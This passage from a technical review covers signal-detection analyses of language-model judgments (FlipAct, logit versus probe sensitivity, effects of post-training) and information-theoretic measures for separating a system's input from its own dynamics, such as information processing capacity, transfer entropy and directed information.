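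The choice of noise trials had a large effect in another of Cacioli's tests. In most cases, correct answers were no more probable than the wrong answers the model had produced, which gave a $d_a$ of about zero. When the wrong answers were chosen at random instead, $d_a$ was between 1.7 and 3.4. A value of $d'$ or $d_a$ describes how well the observer separates the signal from a particular set of alternatives.

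Cacioli's conclusion that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, mainly moves the criterion is doubtful. It rests on the similar $d_a$ values of the tuned and base versions of Llama 3 (1.39 and 1.45), but their AUCs were 0.77 and 0.84, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Under the normal model, a $d_a$ of 1.39 implies an AUC of 0.84, so the normal model must fit the tuned version poorly, and the AUC is the safer comparison.

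### FlipAct

A criterion estimated from ordinary yes-or-no data has no fixed zero point, because the midpoint between the distributions depends on how hard the examples are. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, try to solve this with FlipAct, a set of 1,880 questions. Each question describes a physical situation and a tool, such as a very dry room and a humidifier, and asks whether using the tool would be wise.

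A rule computes the correct answer and the strength of the evidence. The state of the room is a number $v$, with the goal at zero, and the tool changes it by $\delta\mu$, where $\delta$ is the direction and $\mu$ the size of its effect. The evidence is how much closer the tool brings the room to the goal:

$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + \delta\mu|$$

If the room is at −2 and the humidifier adds 2, the evidence is +2 and the answer is yes. If the room is already too wet, at +3, the evidence from the same humidifier is −2 and the answer is no. A model that only associates humidifiers with good outcomes will get one of the two questions wrong.

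Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to how often each model says yes:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\Delta U - \tau)}}$$

The slope $a$ measures sensitivity. The criterion $\tau$ is the level of evidence at which the model outputs "yes" half the time. An observer that follows the rule without bias would have a $\tau$ near zero.

Among 44 open models, sensitivity rose with size within most families. The criterion was well determined for 21 models tested without written reasoning, and 18 of them were conservative. Part of this conservatism came from a preference for the word "no". When the researchers reversed the question to ask whether using the tool would be a mistake, four of 16 models had criteria near zero once this preference was removed, while the other twelve remained reluctant to act.

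The common scale doesn't entirely separate sensitivity from bias. In these data, $\tau$ is almost exactly proportional to $c/d'$, so a modest bias looks extreme in a model with poor sensitivity. The models also responded to whether the evidence was negative but hardly at all to its size, and they accepted actions that left the room no better about as often as helpful ones. Nine of the 21 never said yes to half the questions at any level of evidence, so their $\tau$ is the point where the fitted curve crosses one half, even though the data never do. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign and rank of $\tau$.

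Stronger evidence that sensitivity and criterion are distinct comes from experiments that changed them. The researchers steered four models towards answering yes, then trained unsteered copies to imitate them. In Qwen3-8B, this training moved the criterion $\tau$ from +2.33 to −2.11, while sensitivity $a$ rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and accuracy from only 60% to 64%. Training on the correct answers instead raised $a$ to 1.09 and accuracy to 78%. The imitation training did not significantly change sensitivity in any of the four models, although the data for Qwen3-8B and one other model were too noisy to rule out a change.

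The distinction between sensitivity and bias matters for choosing a remedy. On When2Call, a test of whether models know when to use a software tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 65% and 64%. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time, so they need opposite corrections. A model's criterion on FlipAct did not predict its criterion on When2Call (correlation −0.01), which suggests that the criterion depends on both the model and the task.

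### Evidence that never reaches the answer

A biased criterion can completely hide a system's sensitivity from its reports. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the model answered yes to all of them. Yet the difference between its "yes" and "no" logits ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.89. The difference favored "yes" in every case, and its average was 4.6 standard deviations from zero.

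Accuracy rose from 50% to 81% when the researchers moved the threshold to a value fitted on arguments of other forms. The original answers carried 0 bits of information about validity, but the logits carried at least 0.30 bits. A linear probe on the eighteenth layer was right in 90% of cases, which implies that the layer carried at least 0.52 bits.

Moving the threshold works only if the logit difference depends on the information in question. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, one giving the truth of a statement and the other its length, and the logits depend only on the length. A probe could read the truth from the state without error, but the answer would carry no information about whether the statement is true. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which sets only an upper limit on the information in the answer.

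Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases: a misplaced threshold, a verdict that is not reflected in the logits, and no verdict that a linear probe can find. The table adds a case they omit, in which the logits rank the trials in reverse order.

| AUC of a probe on the state | AUC of the logit difference | Likely explanation of poor answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The criterion is in the wrong place |
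| High | Near 0.5 | The answer does not use the information |
| High | Well below 0.5 | The answer uses evidence that points the wrong way |
| Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | No information that this kind of probe can read |

### Probes and answers on the same texts

The backwards case was common in a study of post-training, the training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models, each with 4 to 12 billion parameters, with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each German text. The texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

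For each text, Laubrock recorded the log-probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. Laubrock then computed the AUC of this score across texts and converted it into $d'$. Laubrock also trained linear probes on the model's internal state at the last position of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, and tested them on texts from sources left out of training. The table gives $d'$ for each model's answers before and after post-training, with the same prompt.

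| | Chat messages | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes (median) | 1.35 | 2.66 | 3.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
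| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

The probes separated the texts well in every model, but the answers mostly did not. Post-training lowered the $d'$ of the answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Average $d'$ fell in all six families, though barely in two. With two further wordings of the prompt included, the mean decline was 0.29. However, $d'$ fell under all three wordings in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and text type, so the decline is an average tendency and not a property of each model.

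Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so the information in the states that the answers missed may have been little more than the vocabulary of the texts. This doesn't matter for testing whether an answer uses the information a state carries.

### Why sensitivity below zero is not bias

A bias towards "human" shifts the evidence for every text by the same amount. If one text has more evidence for "AI" than another, it still does after the shift, so the AUC stays the same. An AUC below 0.5 means that human texts tend to have more evidence for "AI" than AI texts do, and changing the criterion can't cause or fix that.

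A negative $d'$ from one pair of rates would be weaker evidence. For example, if the signal evidence has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, a threshold at 2 gives a hit rate of 7% and a false alarm rate of 16%. The resulting $d'$ is −0.5, even though the signal has more evidence on average and the AUC is 0.59. Laubrock avoided this problem by computing $d'$ from the AUC. Stanislaw and Todorov also mention sampling error and observers who mix up the two answers as possible causes of a negative $d'$. Sampling error could explain the values near zero, but not those around −1.

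Reports that are wrong more often than chance still carry information about the input, as with the reader that always gives the next label. A $d'$ of −1 with a neutral criterion transmits 0.11 bits, the same as a $d'$ of +1.

In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so it had an extreme criterion as well as poor or inverted evidence. To check that the two were separable, Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This moved the criterion by 1.19 on average and $d'$ by only 0.14, in no consistent direction. An ideal observer would shift its log-odds by $\ln(0.8/0.2) - \ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77$ nats. The base models shifted theirs by 0.2 to 1.4 nats, and five of the six post-trained models by 3.7 to 10.9, although the size of the shift depended on the wording.

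The cause of the inversion is partly clear. Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI writing, but the AI chat messages contained fewer of these than the students' messages. The features that distinguish AI text also differ between genres. A probe trained on the newspaper segments put the chat messages in the wrong order, with a $d'$ of about −0.5. A model can therefore score below zero by applying a rule that is right for another kind of text.

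Laubrock tested this explanation by fine-tuning the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The $d'$ of its answers rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages. Probes could still detect the authorship of the chats about as well as before (1.32, compared with 1.42). Across individual chats, the model's answers correlated at 0.68 with the scores of a probe for news authorship trained on the base model. With random labels, the correlation was 0.04. The training apparently taught the model to answer from features it already represented, even where they were misleading. Fine-tuning on the conversations alone did not reproduce the decline seen after ordinary post-training, so the experiment does not show that ordinary post-training causes that decline in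 the same way.

### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect when Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models, with a $d'$ of 4.54, the maximum for 748 pairs of statements. Some of the base models' answers separated them far less well.

| Model | Answers before post-training | Answers after post-training |
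|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

(The two Gemma base models put less than a third of their probability on "true" and "false", so their values are less reliable.)

In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on simple statements without "not" ranked negated statements backwards. It had learned whether the city and country in a statement belong together, which is the reverse of the truth when the statement is negated. The Apertus base model's answers may have followed the same feature, but Laubrock did not check this statement by statement. Supervised fine-tuning repaired both models, and its data contained thousands of true-or-false questions but no detectable questions about AI authorship. This is consistent with post-training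 improving a judgment when the data include valid examples of it, though two training sets are weak evidence.

### Locating the change

To find out which part of the model had changed the answers, Laubrock stitched the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of another. For the textbook summaries, the $d'$ of Apertus was 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 after it. It was 0.59 when the first eight of the 32 layers came from the base version and the rest from the fine-tuned one, and −0.50 with the reverse combination. The early layers were therefore enough to produce the difference, even though the answer comes from the last layer. For the negated statements, the important layers were mainly 9 to 16.

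The stitched models sometimes judged better or worse than both of the models they came from, and both Apertus values are examples of this. Exchanging weights can therefore have effects of its own, so the results are more reliable evidence of where the relevant weights are than of how they produce the effect.

Activation patching is more selective because it replaces one model's states with another's only at chosen positions of the prompt and at one layer. At layer 16, giving the fine-tuned Apertus the base version's states for the text left $d'$ near zero, while giving it those for the question and answer cue after the text raised $d'$ to 0.41, nearly the base level. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern. By the middle of the network, then, the difference lay in the positions that take up information from the text, not in the representation of the text.

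Results were less uniform in lower layers. For authorship, the states of the text carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2. For negated statements, the statement's states mattered most in OLMo 2. Replacing only those states at layer 12 transferred 82% of the improvement to the base model, compared with at most 23% at any layer in Apertus. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could use the new representation. Patching the states after the statement shows where the difference lies at a given depth, but not which computation created it, because those states already contain information from the statement that was added in earlier layers.

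## Separating the input's influence from the system's own dynamics over time

In a prompt, the states at later positions contain information from earlier ones. The same is true of any system that runs through time. Its state at step $t$ depends on its previous state, the current input and noise:

$$x_t = f(x_{t-1}, u_t, v_t)$$

The external source acts through $u_t$, and the system's own dynamics act through $x_{t-1}$ and $v_t$. But the previous state also contains traces of earlier inputs, so the formula alone doesn't separate the two influences. Kotoku, Martínez-Peña and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reconstructing the information processing capacity of physical systems from noisy observations* that noise can disturb the input, the updating of the state, or only the measurement. Measurement noise is the mildest because it never affects later states.

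### Replaying the same input

The simplest test is to run the system twice with the same input sequence but different starting states, and measure the distance between the two states at each step. Suppose the state is one number that follows $x_t = 0.9\,x_{t-1} + u_t$. The inputs are the same in both runs, so the difference between the states shrinks by a tenth at every step and falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 steps. With 1 in place of 0.9, the difference would never shrink. *Reservoir Computing Beyond Memory-Nonlinearity Trade-off* calls such convergence common-signal-induced synchronization and lists recurrent neural networks, soft materials, and optoelectronic and quantum systems among the systems that show it.

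A system that ignores its input and comes to rest would also converge, so convergence alone doesn't show that the input matters. The experimenter must also compare runs that start in the same state but receive different inputs.

| Same input, different starting states | Different inputs, same starting state | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs converge | Runs separate | The input determines the state in the long run |
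| Runs converge | Runs stay identical | The system ignores the input and forgets where it started |
| Runs stay apart | Runs separate | Both the input and the starting state have lasting effects |
| Runs stay apart | Runs stay identical | Only the own dynamics matter |

If the system is noisy, no two runs will match exactly. Repeating the same input from the same starting state shows how far apart runs end up through noise alone.

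A system has the echo state property if its long-run state depends only on the input sequence, not the starting state. It has fading memory if recent inputs affect the state most and older ones hardly at all. More precisely, for any tolerance there must be some number of steps $h$ such that the last $h$ inputs predict the state to within that tolerance, whatever came before. In the example, an input from 44 steps ago has 1% of its original effect, so the effects of old inputs fade as fast as the effect of the starting state.

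*Emerging opportunities and challenges for the future of reservoir computing* gives two conditions for recurrent networks with an S-shaped response, both based on the weight matrix that links each state to the next. The network has the echo state property if the matrix's largest singular value (the most it can stretch any vector) is below 1. It is unstable and lacks the property if the matrix's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is above 1.

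A network that fails the second condition can still converge for some inputs. Take a single unit that follows $x_t = \tanh(1.5\,x_{t-1} + u_t)$. Without input, it has two stable states, 0.86 and −0.86. Two runs that start in different states stay 1.72 apart. A single input of 3 moves them to 0.9996 and 0.937, and both then settle at 0.86 if no further input arrives. The result of a replay test therefore applies only to inputs like those the experimenter used.

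In a language model, the cache left by earlier text corresponds to the starting state. An experimenter can put two different openings before the same long passage and compare the activations at matching tokens. The architecture doesn't force these activations to converge, because attention can use the first token as long as that token remains in the context. A language model may therefore lack fading memory within its context, even though every run from an empty cache is reproducible.

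### Counting the functions of past input

A replay test doesn't show what the state retains about earlier inputs. Information processing capacity, a measure that dates from 2012, does this by counting how many independent functions of past input an observer can read linearly from the state. Despite the name, it isn't measured in bits and has little to do with channel capacity. The procedure is as follows:

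1. Drive the system with independent random inputs, for example uniform between −1 and 1, and discard the first stretch of the recording. Because the inputs are independent, any memory must come from the system and not from inputs that resemble earlier ones.
2. Choose a target $z$, which is a function of past inputs, such as the input three steps ago or the product of the last two inputs.
3. Find the weighted sum of the $N$ state variables that comes closest to the target, and compute the capacity for that target:

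$$C(z) = 1 - \frac{\text{smallest mean squared error}}{\langle z^2 \rangle}$$

4. Repeat this for many targets and add up the capacities.

Here $\langle\ \rangle$ is an average over time, and all variables have a mean of zero. A capacity of 1 means the readout reproduces the target perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the mean. The readout is linear, like many probes, so any nonlinear computation must come from the system.

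The targets must be orthogonal, meaning the average product of any two is zero. Otherwise the sum would count the same memory twice. For uniform inputs, the usual targets are Legendre polynomials, such as $u$ and $(3u^2-1)/2$, and products of these polynomials evaluated on inputs at different delays.

The total cannot exceed $N$. To see why, replace the state variables with $N$ weighted sums of them, $s_1, \ldots, s_N$, that are uncorrelated with one another and have a variance of 1. This doesn't change what a linear readout can do. For a target $y$ that also has a variance of 1,

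$$C(y) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \langle y\,s_n \rangle^2$$

Each term is a squared correlation, the share of the variance of $s_n$ that $y$ accounts for. Orthogonal targets account for separate shares, so the shares of one variable cannot add up to more than 1. With $N$ variables, the total is at most $N$.

If the system has fading memory, past inputs determine every state variable. A complete set of targets then accounts for all the variance, and the total reaches $N$ if no variable is a weighted sum of the others. If the total were 40 for 50 linearly independent variables, the tested functions of the input would account for 80% of the variance, averaged over the $s_n$. The other 20% could come from noise, chaotic activity, a starting state that the system has not forgotten, or functions of the input that the experimenter didn't test.

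Mutual information would not reveal this structure. Kotoku and colleagues give the example of a state that holds a noisy copy of the last input. Adding the square, cube and higher powers of that copy provides no new information, but it lets a linear readout extract many more functions.

The estimate needs long recordings. With $N$ state variables and $T$ time steps, even a target unrelated to the state gets a capacity of about $N/T$ by chance. For 50 variables and a million steps, that is 0.00005. With 10,000 steps it is 0.005, so the capacities of 10,000 unrelated targets would add up to about 50, the theoretical maximum for the total. Experimenters therefore set capacities below a threshold to zero, or fit the readout on one part of the recording and test it on another.

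### The logistic map and the echo state network

The paper that introduced the measure reports simulations of a million steps with uniform random inputs. One system was the logistic map, a single variable whose next value is $\rho x(1-x)$, with the input added. Without input, it becomes unstable when $\rho$ exceeds 3. Another was an echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed random weights, here with 50 tanh units. Its weight matrix was scaled to a largest singular value of 1, then multiplied by a feedback gain $\rho$. The network is certain to have fading memory if $\rho$ is below 1, and without input it is unstable if $\rho$ is above 1.

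When the input was very weak, the total capacity stayed close to $N$ until $\rho$ reached the point of instability, then dropped rapidly. The theory predicts this pattern if the system's own dynamics take over at that point. With stronger input, the decline began at a lower $\rho$ and was more gradual.

The researchers gave two explanations. Strong input stabilises the system, which makes the transition less abrupt. Strong input also makes the response more nonlinear, so more of the capacity lies in complicated functions whose individual capacities fall below the threshold. In the network, any shortfall at a $\rho$ below 1 must have the second cause, because fading memory is guaranteed there. A total capacity below $N$ therefore proves independent activity only if the experimenter has tested enough functions.

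The individual capacities show how a system transforms its input. When $\rho$ was 0.95 for the network and 2.5 for the map, stronger input shifted capacity from linear to nonlinear functions. The network had almost no capacity for polynomials of even degree, because reversing the sign of every input to a tanh network reverses the sign of every state.

An unmeasured input has the same effect as noise. If $K$ equally strong random inputs drive a linear system, the capacity for functions of any one of them is $N/K$. In a nonlinear system, this capacity tends to be lower because some of the total is used for products of different inputs.

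### What noise removes and what it changes

Kotoku and colleagues split a noisy state into $\bar r(u)$, its average over the noise for a given input history, and a fluctuation $\xi$ around that average. They call $\bar r$ the noise-free component. If $\bar r$ has $N$ linearly independent variables, the total capacity of the noisy state is at most

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{1+q_n}$$

where $q_n$ is the ratio of noise variance to signal variance in one direction of the state. If noise and signal are equally strong in every direction, the total is half of $N$.

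The noise-free component is not the same as the unperturbed system, which is how the system would behave if there were no noise at all. Take a state without memory that computes $r(u) = (5u^3 - 3u)/2$. This function is uncorrelated with $u$, so a linear readout cannot recover the input from it. The capacity is 1 for the cubic function and 0 for $u$. Now add normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the input. Averaging over the noise gives

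$$\bar r(u) = r(u) + \tfrac{15}{2}\sigma^2 u$$

The noise blurs the curve and gives it an overall slope that the original lacked. The table gives the values from the formulas of Kotoku and colleagues for $\sigma = 0.5$.

| State | Capacity for $u$ | Capacity for the cubic function | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed system | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise-free component | 0.89 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Noisy state | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

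The noise reduced the total by more than 80% but made the input easier to read. An experimenter who averaged thousands of replays would find that the system mostly passes on its input, although it does not do this without noise. Averaging removes the fluctuations around the mean response, but not the effect of noise on the mean.

Averaging also uses up data, since every replay shortens the input sequence that the experimenter can afford. Kotoku and colleagues therefore propose covariance reconstruction by orthogonal projection (CROP). Noise that is independent of the input averages out when an experimenter correlates the state with any function of the input. CROP uses these correlations to rebuild the covariance matrix of the noise-free component:

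$$\langle \bar r\,\bar r^{\mathsf T}\rangle \approx \sum_{l} \langle y_l\,r'\rangle\,\langle y_l\,r'\rangle^{\mathsf T}$$

Here $r'$ is the noisy state and the $y_l$ are the orthogonal targets. The experimenter then calculates the capacities with this matrix instead of the covariance of the noisy state.

In a simulated system with 100 variables and a million time steps, noise reduced the total capacity from 100 to about 50. CROP recovered a distribution close to that of the unperturbed system, except for some functions of high degree. With the same amount of data, averaging over 10, 100 or 1,000 replays was less accurate, and 1,000 replays gave a lower total than 100 because each run was so short. In a simulated quantum system with 63 measured quantities, the total capacity was about 31 with noise and about 60 without it. CROP gave about 60, and the best averaging scheme gave about 48.

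The recovered total is weak evidence that the correction works, because with unlimited data the CROP formula always gives a total equal to the number of linearly independent variables in the noise-free component, however strong the noise is. A better test is whether the capacities for individual functions are right. For polynomials up to degree three in the 100-variable system, the errors in these capacities added up to only about a tenth of the true capacity, even at fairly high noise levels. The experimenter still needs the uncorrected total to find out how much of the state's variation comes from noise.

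### Transfer entropy

Capacity requires an input that the experimenter can set at random. For recordings of systems that nobody controls, the most common measure is transfer entropy, which Schreiber introduced in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000). It is the information that the source's past gives about the system's next state beyond what the system's own past gives. In the simplest form, which uses only the latest value of the source,

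$$T_{U \to X} = H(X_{t+1}\,|\,X_t, \ldots, X_{t-k+1}) - H(X_{t+1}\,|\,X_t, \ldots, X_{t-k+1}, U_t)$$

where $k$ is the number of past states included.

Suppose one coin toss at the start of each session switches both a lamp and a neuron on or off, and from then on each copies its own last state. Over many sessions, the neuron's next state has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing the lamp's state removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the neuron's own last state also removes all of it, so both terms of the transfer entropy are zero, and so is their difference. The first row of the table shows this case.

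| Lamp | Neuron's next state | Mutual information | Transfer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its starting state | Copies the neuron's own last state | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| New coin toss at each step | Copies the lamp | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| New coin toss at each step | Changes if the lamp is on, otherwise stays the same | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Keeps its starting state | Copies the lamp | 1 bit | 0 bits |

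In the third row, the lamp influences the neuron, but mutual information does not detect this because the lamp's effect depends on the neuron's previous state. In the last row, the lamp completely controls the neuron, but the transfer entropy is zero because the lamp never changes. The recordings in the first and last rows are identical, so no measure could distinguish them. An experimenter could tell the two cases apart only by switching the lamp during the session.

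Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated chain of units in which each unit influenced only the next. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a pattern that alternated between two states. The mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, but the transfer entropy was zero because they were exchanging no new information. The transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with zero at every coupling strength.

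*Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) points out that transfer entropy can count a system's own memory as transfer if the calculation includes too few of the system's past states ($k$). For example, suppose a neuron always repeats its state from two steps earlier, and a lamp shows the neuron's previous state. With $k = 1$, the lamp seems to transfer 1 bit to the neuron, because it supplies the older state that the calculation left out. With $k = 2$, the transfer entropy is correctly zero.

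A longer past requires more data. With five past states of the neuron and five of the lamp, the table of counts has $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ cells, and the sampling bias grows with the number of cells. Transfer entropy also needs the same protection against shared drift as any other measure computed from time series.

Weak influences are hard to detect. In *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025) calculated the transfer entropy between randomly moving particles joined by springs. For weak springs, the transfer entropy was proportional to the square of the spring's strength, so halving the strength cut the transfer entropy to a quarter.

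### Directed information

Transfer entropy in this form covers only the effect of past inputs on the next state. If the input acts within the same time step, as in the equation at the start of this section, it can miss the influence entirely. Directed information includes the current input and adds up the contributions of all $n$ steps. Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, define it as

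$$I(U^n \to X^n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(U^i; X_i\,|\,X^{i-1})$$

where $U^i$ stands for all inputs up to step $i$. It equals the transfer entropy, with the whole past included, summed over the steps, plus the information that each input gives about the state at the same step.

Directed information also splits the mutual information between two whole sequences by direction:

$$I(U^n; X^n) = I(U^n \to X^n) + I(X^{n-1} \to U^n)$$

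Suppose a coin toss sets the lamp at each of ten steps, and the neuron copies the lamp one step later. The two sequences share 9 bits of mutual information, all of which flow from lamp to neuron. If the coin set the neuron instead and the lamp copied it one step later, the mutual information would be the same, but all of it would flow from neuron to lamp.

### Hidden causes and combined causes

Neither measure proves that one recorded signal influences another. Suppose a hidden coin toss sets the lamp at each step and the neuron one step later. The lamp then seems to transfer 1 bit per step to the neuron, although covering the lamp would not change the neuron. Conditioning on the hidden cause removes this error if someone has recorded it. Schreiber measured a stronger transfer from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction in a patient with sleep apnoea, but noted that both could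 be responding to an outside trigger. If the experimenter sets the input at random, no hidden cause can drive both the input and the system.

Leaving out an input can also cause the opposite mistake, attributing the input's rhythm to the system's own dynamics. To avoid this, *BRAID* (Vahidi, Sani and Shanechi, 2025) includes measured inputs in a recurrent network that models brain activity. The paper applies the network to activity in the motor cortex of a monkey reaching for targets on a screen, with the target's position as the input. With 16 state variables, forecasts of the hand's movement 200 milliseconds ahead correlated at 0.80 with the actual movement, compared with 0.67 for a similar model without inputs. For neural activity, the correlations were 0.33 with inputs and 0.21 without.

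These figures show that the target's position matters, but they are weaker evidence that the model separated the two influences correctly. BRAID also received the target positions for most of the period it was predicting, and the other model did not. Better evidence comes from simulations with known dynamics, in which BRAID recovered the system's own dynamics more accurately than models that left out the input or allowed only linear relations. Unmeasured inputs, such as signals from other brain areas, can still be mistaken for the system's own dynamics.

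Two inputs can jointly influence a system even when neither alone carries information about its state. Suppose a neuron fires only if exactly one of two lamps was on, and a separate coin toss sets each lamp. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) finds that the transfer entropy from each input is zero in this case, although the two inputs together account for the full bit of the output's entropy.

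The system's own past can be one of the two causes, as in the third row of the lamp table. There the transfer entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a neuron that copies the lamp. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) concludes that transfer entropy cannot distinguish these cases. *Information Flows?* (2015) argues that transfer entropy doesn't measure flow, because it attributes to the source an influence that exists only in combination with the past state.

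### Deterministic systems

When variables are continuous and only the inputs are random, transfer entropy can be infinite whether the input's influence is strong or barely noticeable. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, consider a system whose next state is an exact function of its last state and the input. If the input has no effect, the transfer entropy is zero. If the last state leaves a continuous range of possible next states, the transfer entropy is infinite, because also knowing the exact input narrows that range to a single value, which is an unlimited gain in precision.

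Estimates come out finite because the data are limited and the experimenter applies bins or smoothing. Suppose the next state is the fractional part of $d$ times the input, the input is uniform between 0 and 1, and the experimenter sorts inputs and next states into 300 equal bins each. The binned information is $\log_2(300/d)$ bits, which is 7.2 bits for $d = 2$ and 1.6 bits for $d = 100$. The difference is real, since a larger $d$ makes the next state harder to predict from an approximate input. But doubling the number of bins would add 1 bit to both figures, so estimates are only comparable when they use the same bins. This problem led to the dispute about compression in neural networks.

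### When outputs become inputs

A language model generating text takes each token it produces as its next input. Suppose that at every step two tokens are equally likely and the software picks one at random. The model's next state identifies the token, so the transfer entropy from tokens to states is 1 bit per step. That bit comes from the random choice, not from an external input. If the software always picks the most likely token instead, the previous state already determines the choice and the transfer entropy is zero. In both cases, a different token could have changed the model's next state.

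Feedback makes observing an input different from setting it. A token the model has just written tends to fit the model's earlier states, so it is evidence about those states as well as a cause of later ones. Tsur and colleagues quantify this difference for the case with no hidden causes. They compare the distribution of states that accompanies an observed input sequence with the distribution that would follow if someone imposed the same sequence. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two is the feedback term, $I(X^{n-1} \to U^n)$.

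The feedback term is zero if the experimenter draws the inputs at random in advance. For a language model, this means feeding in a prepared text token by token, regardless of what the model would have written.

### Dividing influence into individual, external and joint parts

Even without feedback, information measures depend on how often each state and input occur, as the lamp that never changes shows. Liardi and colleagues suggest separating this from the system's mechanism by perturbing the system. Yang, Pan and Zhang (2025), in *Quantifying system-environment synergistic information by effective information decomposition*, do so by setting the system's state $X_t$ and its environment $E_t$ independently, with every combination equally likely. They then calculate three quantities for the next state:

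- Individual influence is $I(X_t; X_{t+1})$, the information from the system's own state alone.
- External influence is $I(E_t; X_{t+1})$, the information from the environment alone.
- Joint influence is $I(X_t, E_t; X_{t+1})$ minus the other two, the information available only from both together.

The table gives the results for a neuron and a lamp.

| Neuron's next state | Individual | External | Joint |
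|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its own last state | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Copies the lamp | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Matches the lamp in 80% of trials | 0 | 0.28 bits | 0 |
| Changes if the lamp is on | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Fires only if it fired before and the lamp is on | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits | 0.19 bits |

If one coin toss fixed both the lamp and the neuron for the whole session, the first two rows would give identical recordings, but the intervention would still distinguish them. The method also distinguishes copying the lamp from changing in response to it, which transfer entropy cannot do.

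In ordinary recordings, the system's state and its environment often carry the same information, so an analyst has to choose how to divide it. Setting the state and the environment independently avoids this. Yang and colleagues prove that the shared information is then zero, so what remains after the subtraction is purely joint. The proof relies on a particular set of axioms for dividing information, and no known formula satisfies all of them for sources in general.

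Yang and colleagues applied the method to cellular automata, rows of cells that each update from their own state and those of their neighbours. Under some rules, the mutual information between a cell's successive states depended heavily on the row's starting pattern. The joint influence did not, because it is a property of the rule. In 63 published models of gene regulation, groups of three genes connected in a feedback loop had the highest joint influence. Groups with more joint influence also tended to settle into a wider variety of steady states when their surroundings changed (correlation 0.49).

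The calculation requires the complete table of transition probabilities. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated data to estimate this table, and the results closely followed the true values, but the system had only three binary variables and two binary inputs. The method also assumes that states are discrete, that there are only two sources, and that the next state depends only on the current step. As with channel capacity, making all combinations equally likely can give weight to situations that never occur in practice. For example, a neuron might respond to the lamp only in a state it never enters on its own, but the calculation would still count half of its possible states as sensitive to light.

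## Separating what a model was given from what it would have supplied itself

A trained model's own dynamics include what it has learned to expect. If a model calls the stop sign in a photograph red, the answer may come from the photograph or from training text in which stop signs are always red. Similarly, when a model answers a question about a document on a familiar subject, the answer may come from the document or from what the model learned in training.

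Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models the questions from six benchmarks of image and video understanding but withheld the pictures. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described images they had not been given. A small text-only model, fine-tuned on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, beat all the leading models on new questions from that benchmark, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked to guess, so a test without the image should otherwise leave the prompt unchanged.

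These figures depend on the questions as much as on the models. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models correctly answered 40–69% of questions of the easiest type with the image and only 5–9% without it. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that deleting a random three quarters of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% on POPE, a test of whether models can tell if an object is in a picture. That is weak evidence that models don't need the picture, because the remaining tokens come from all over it and may still show the object.

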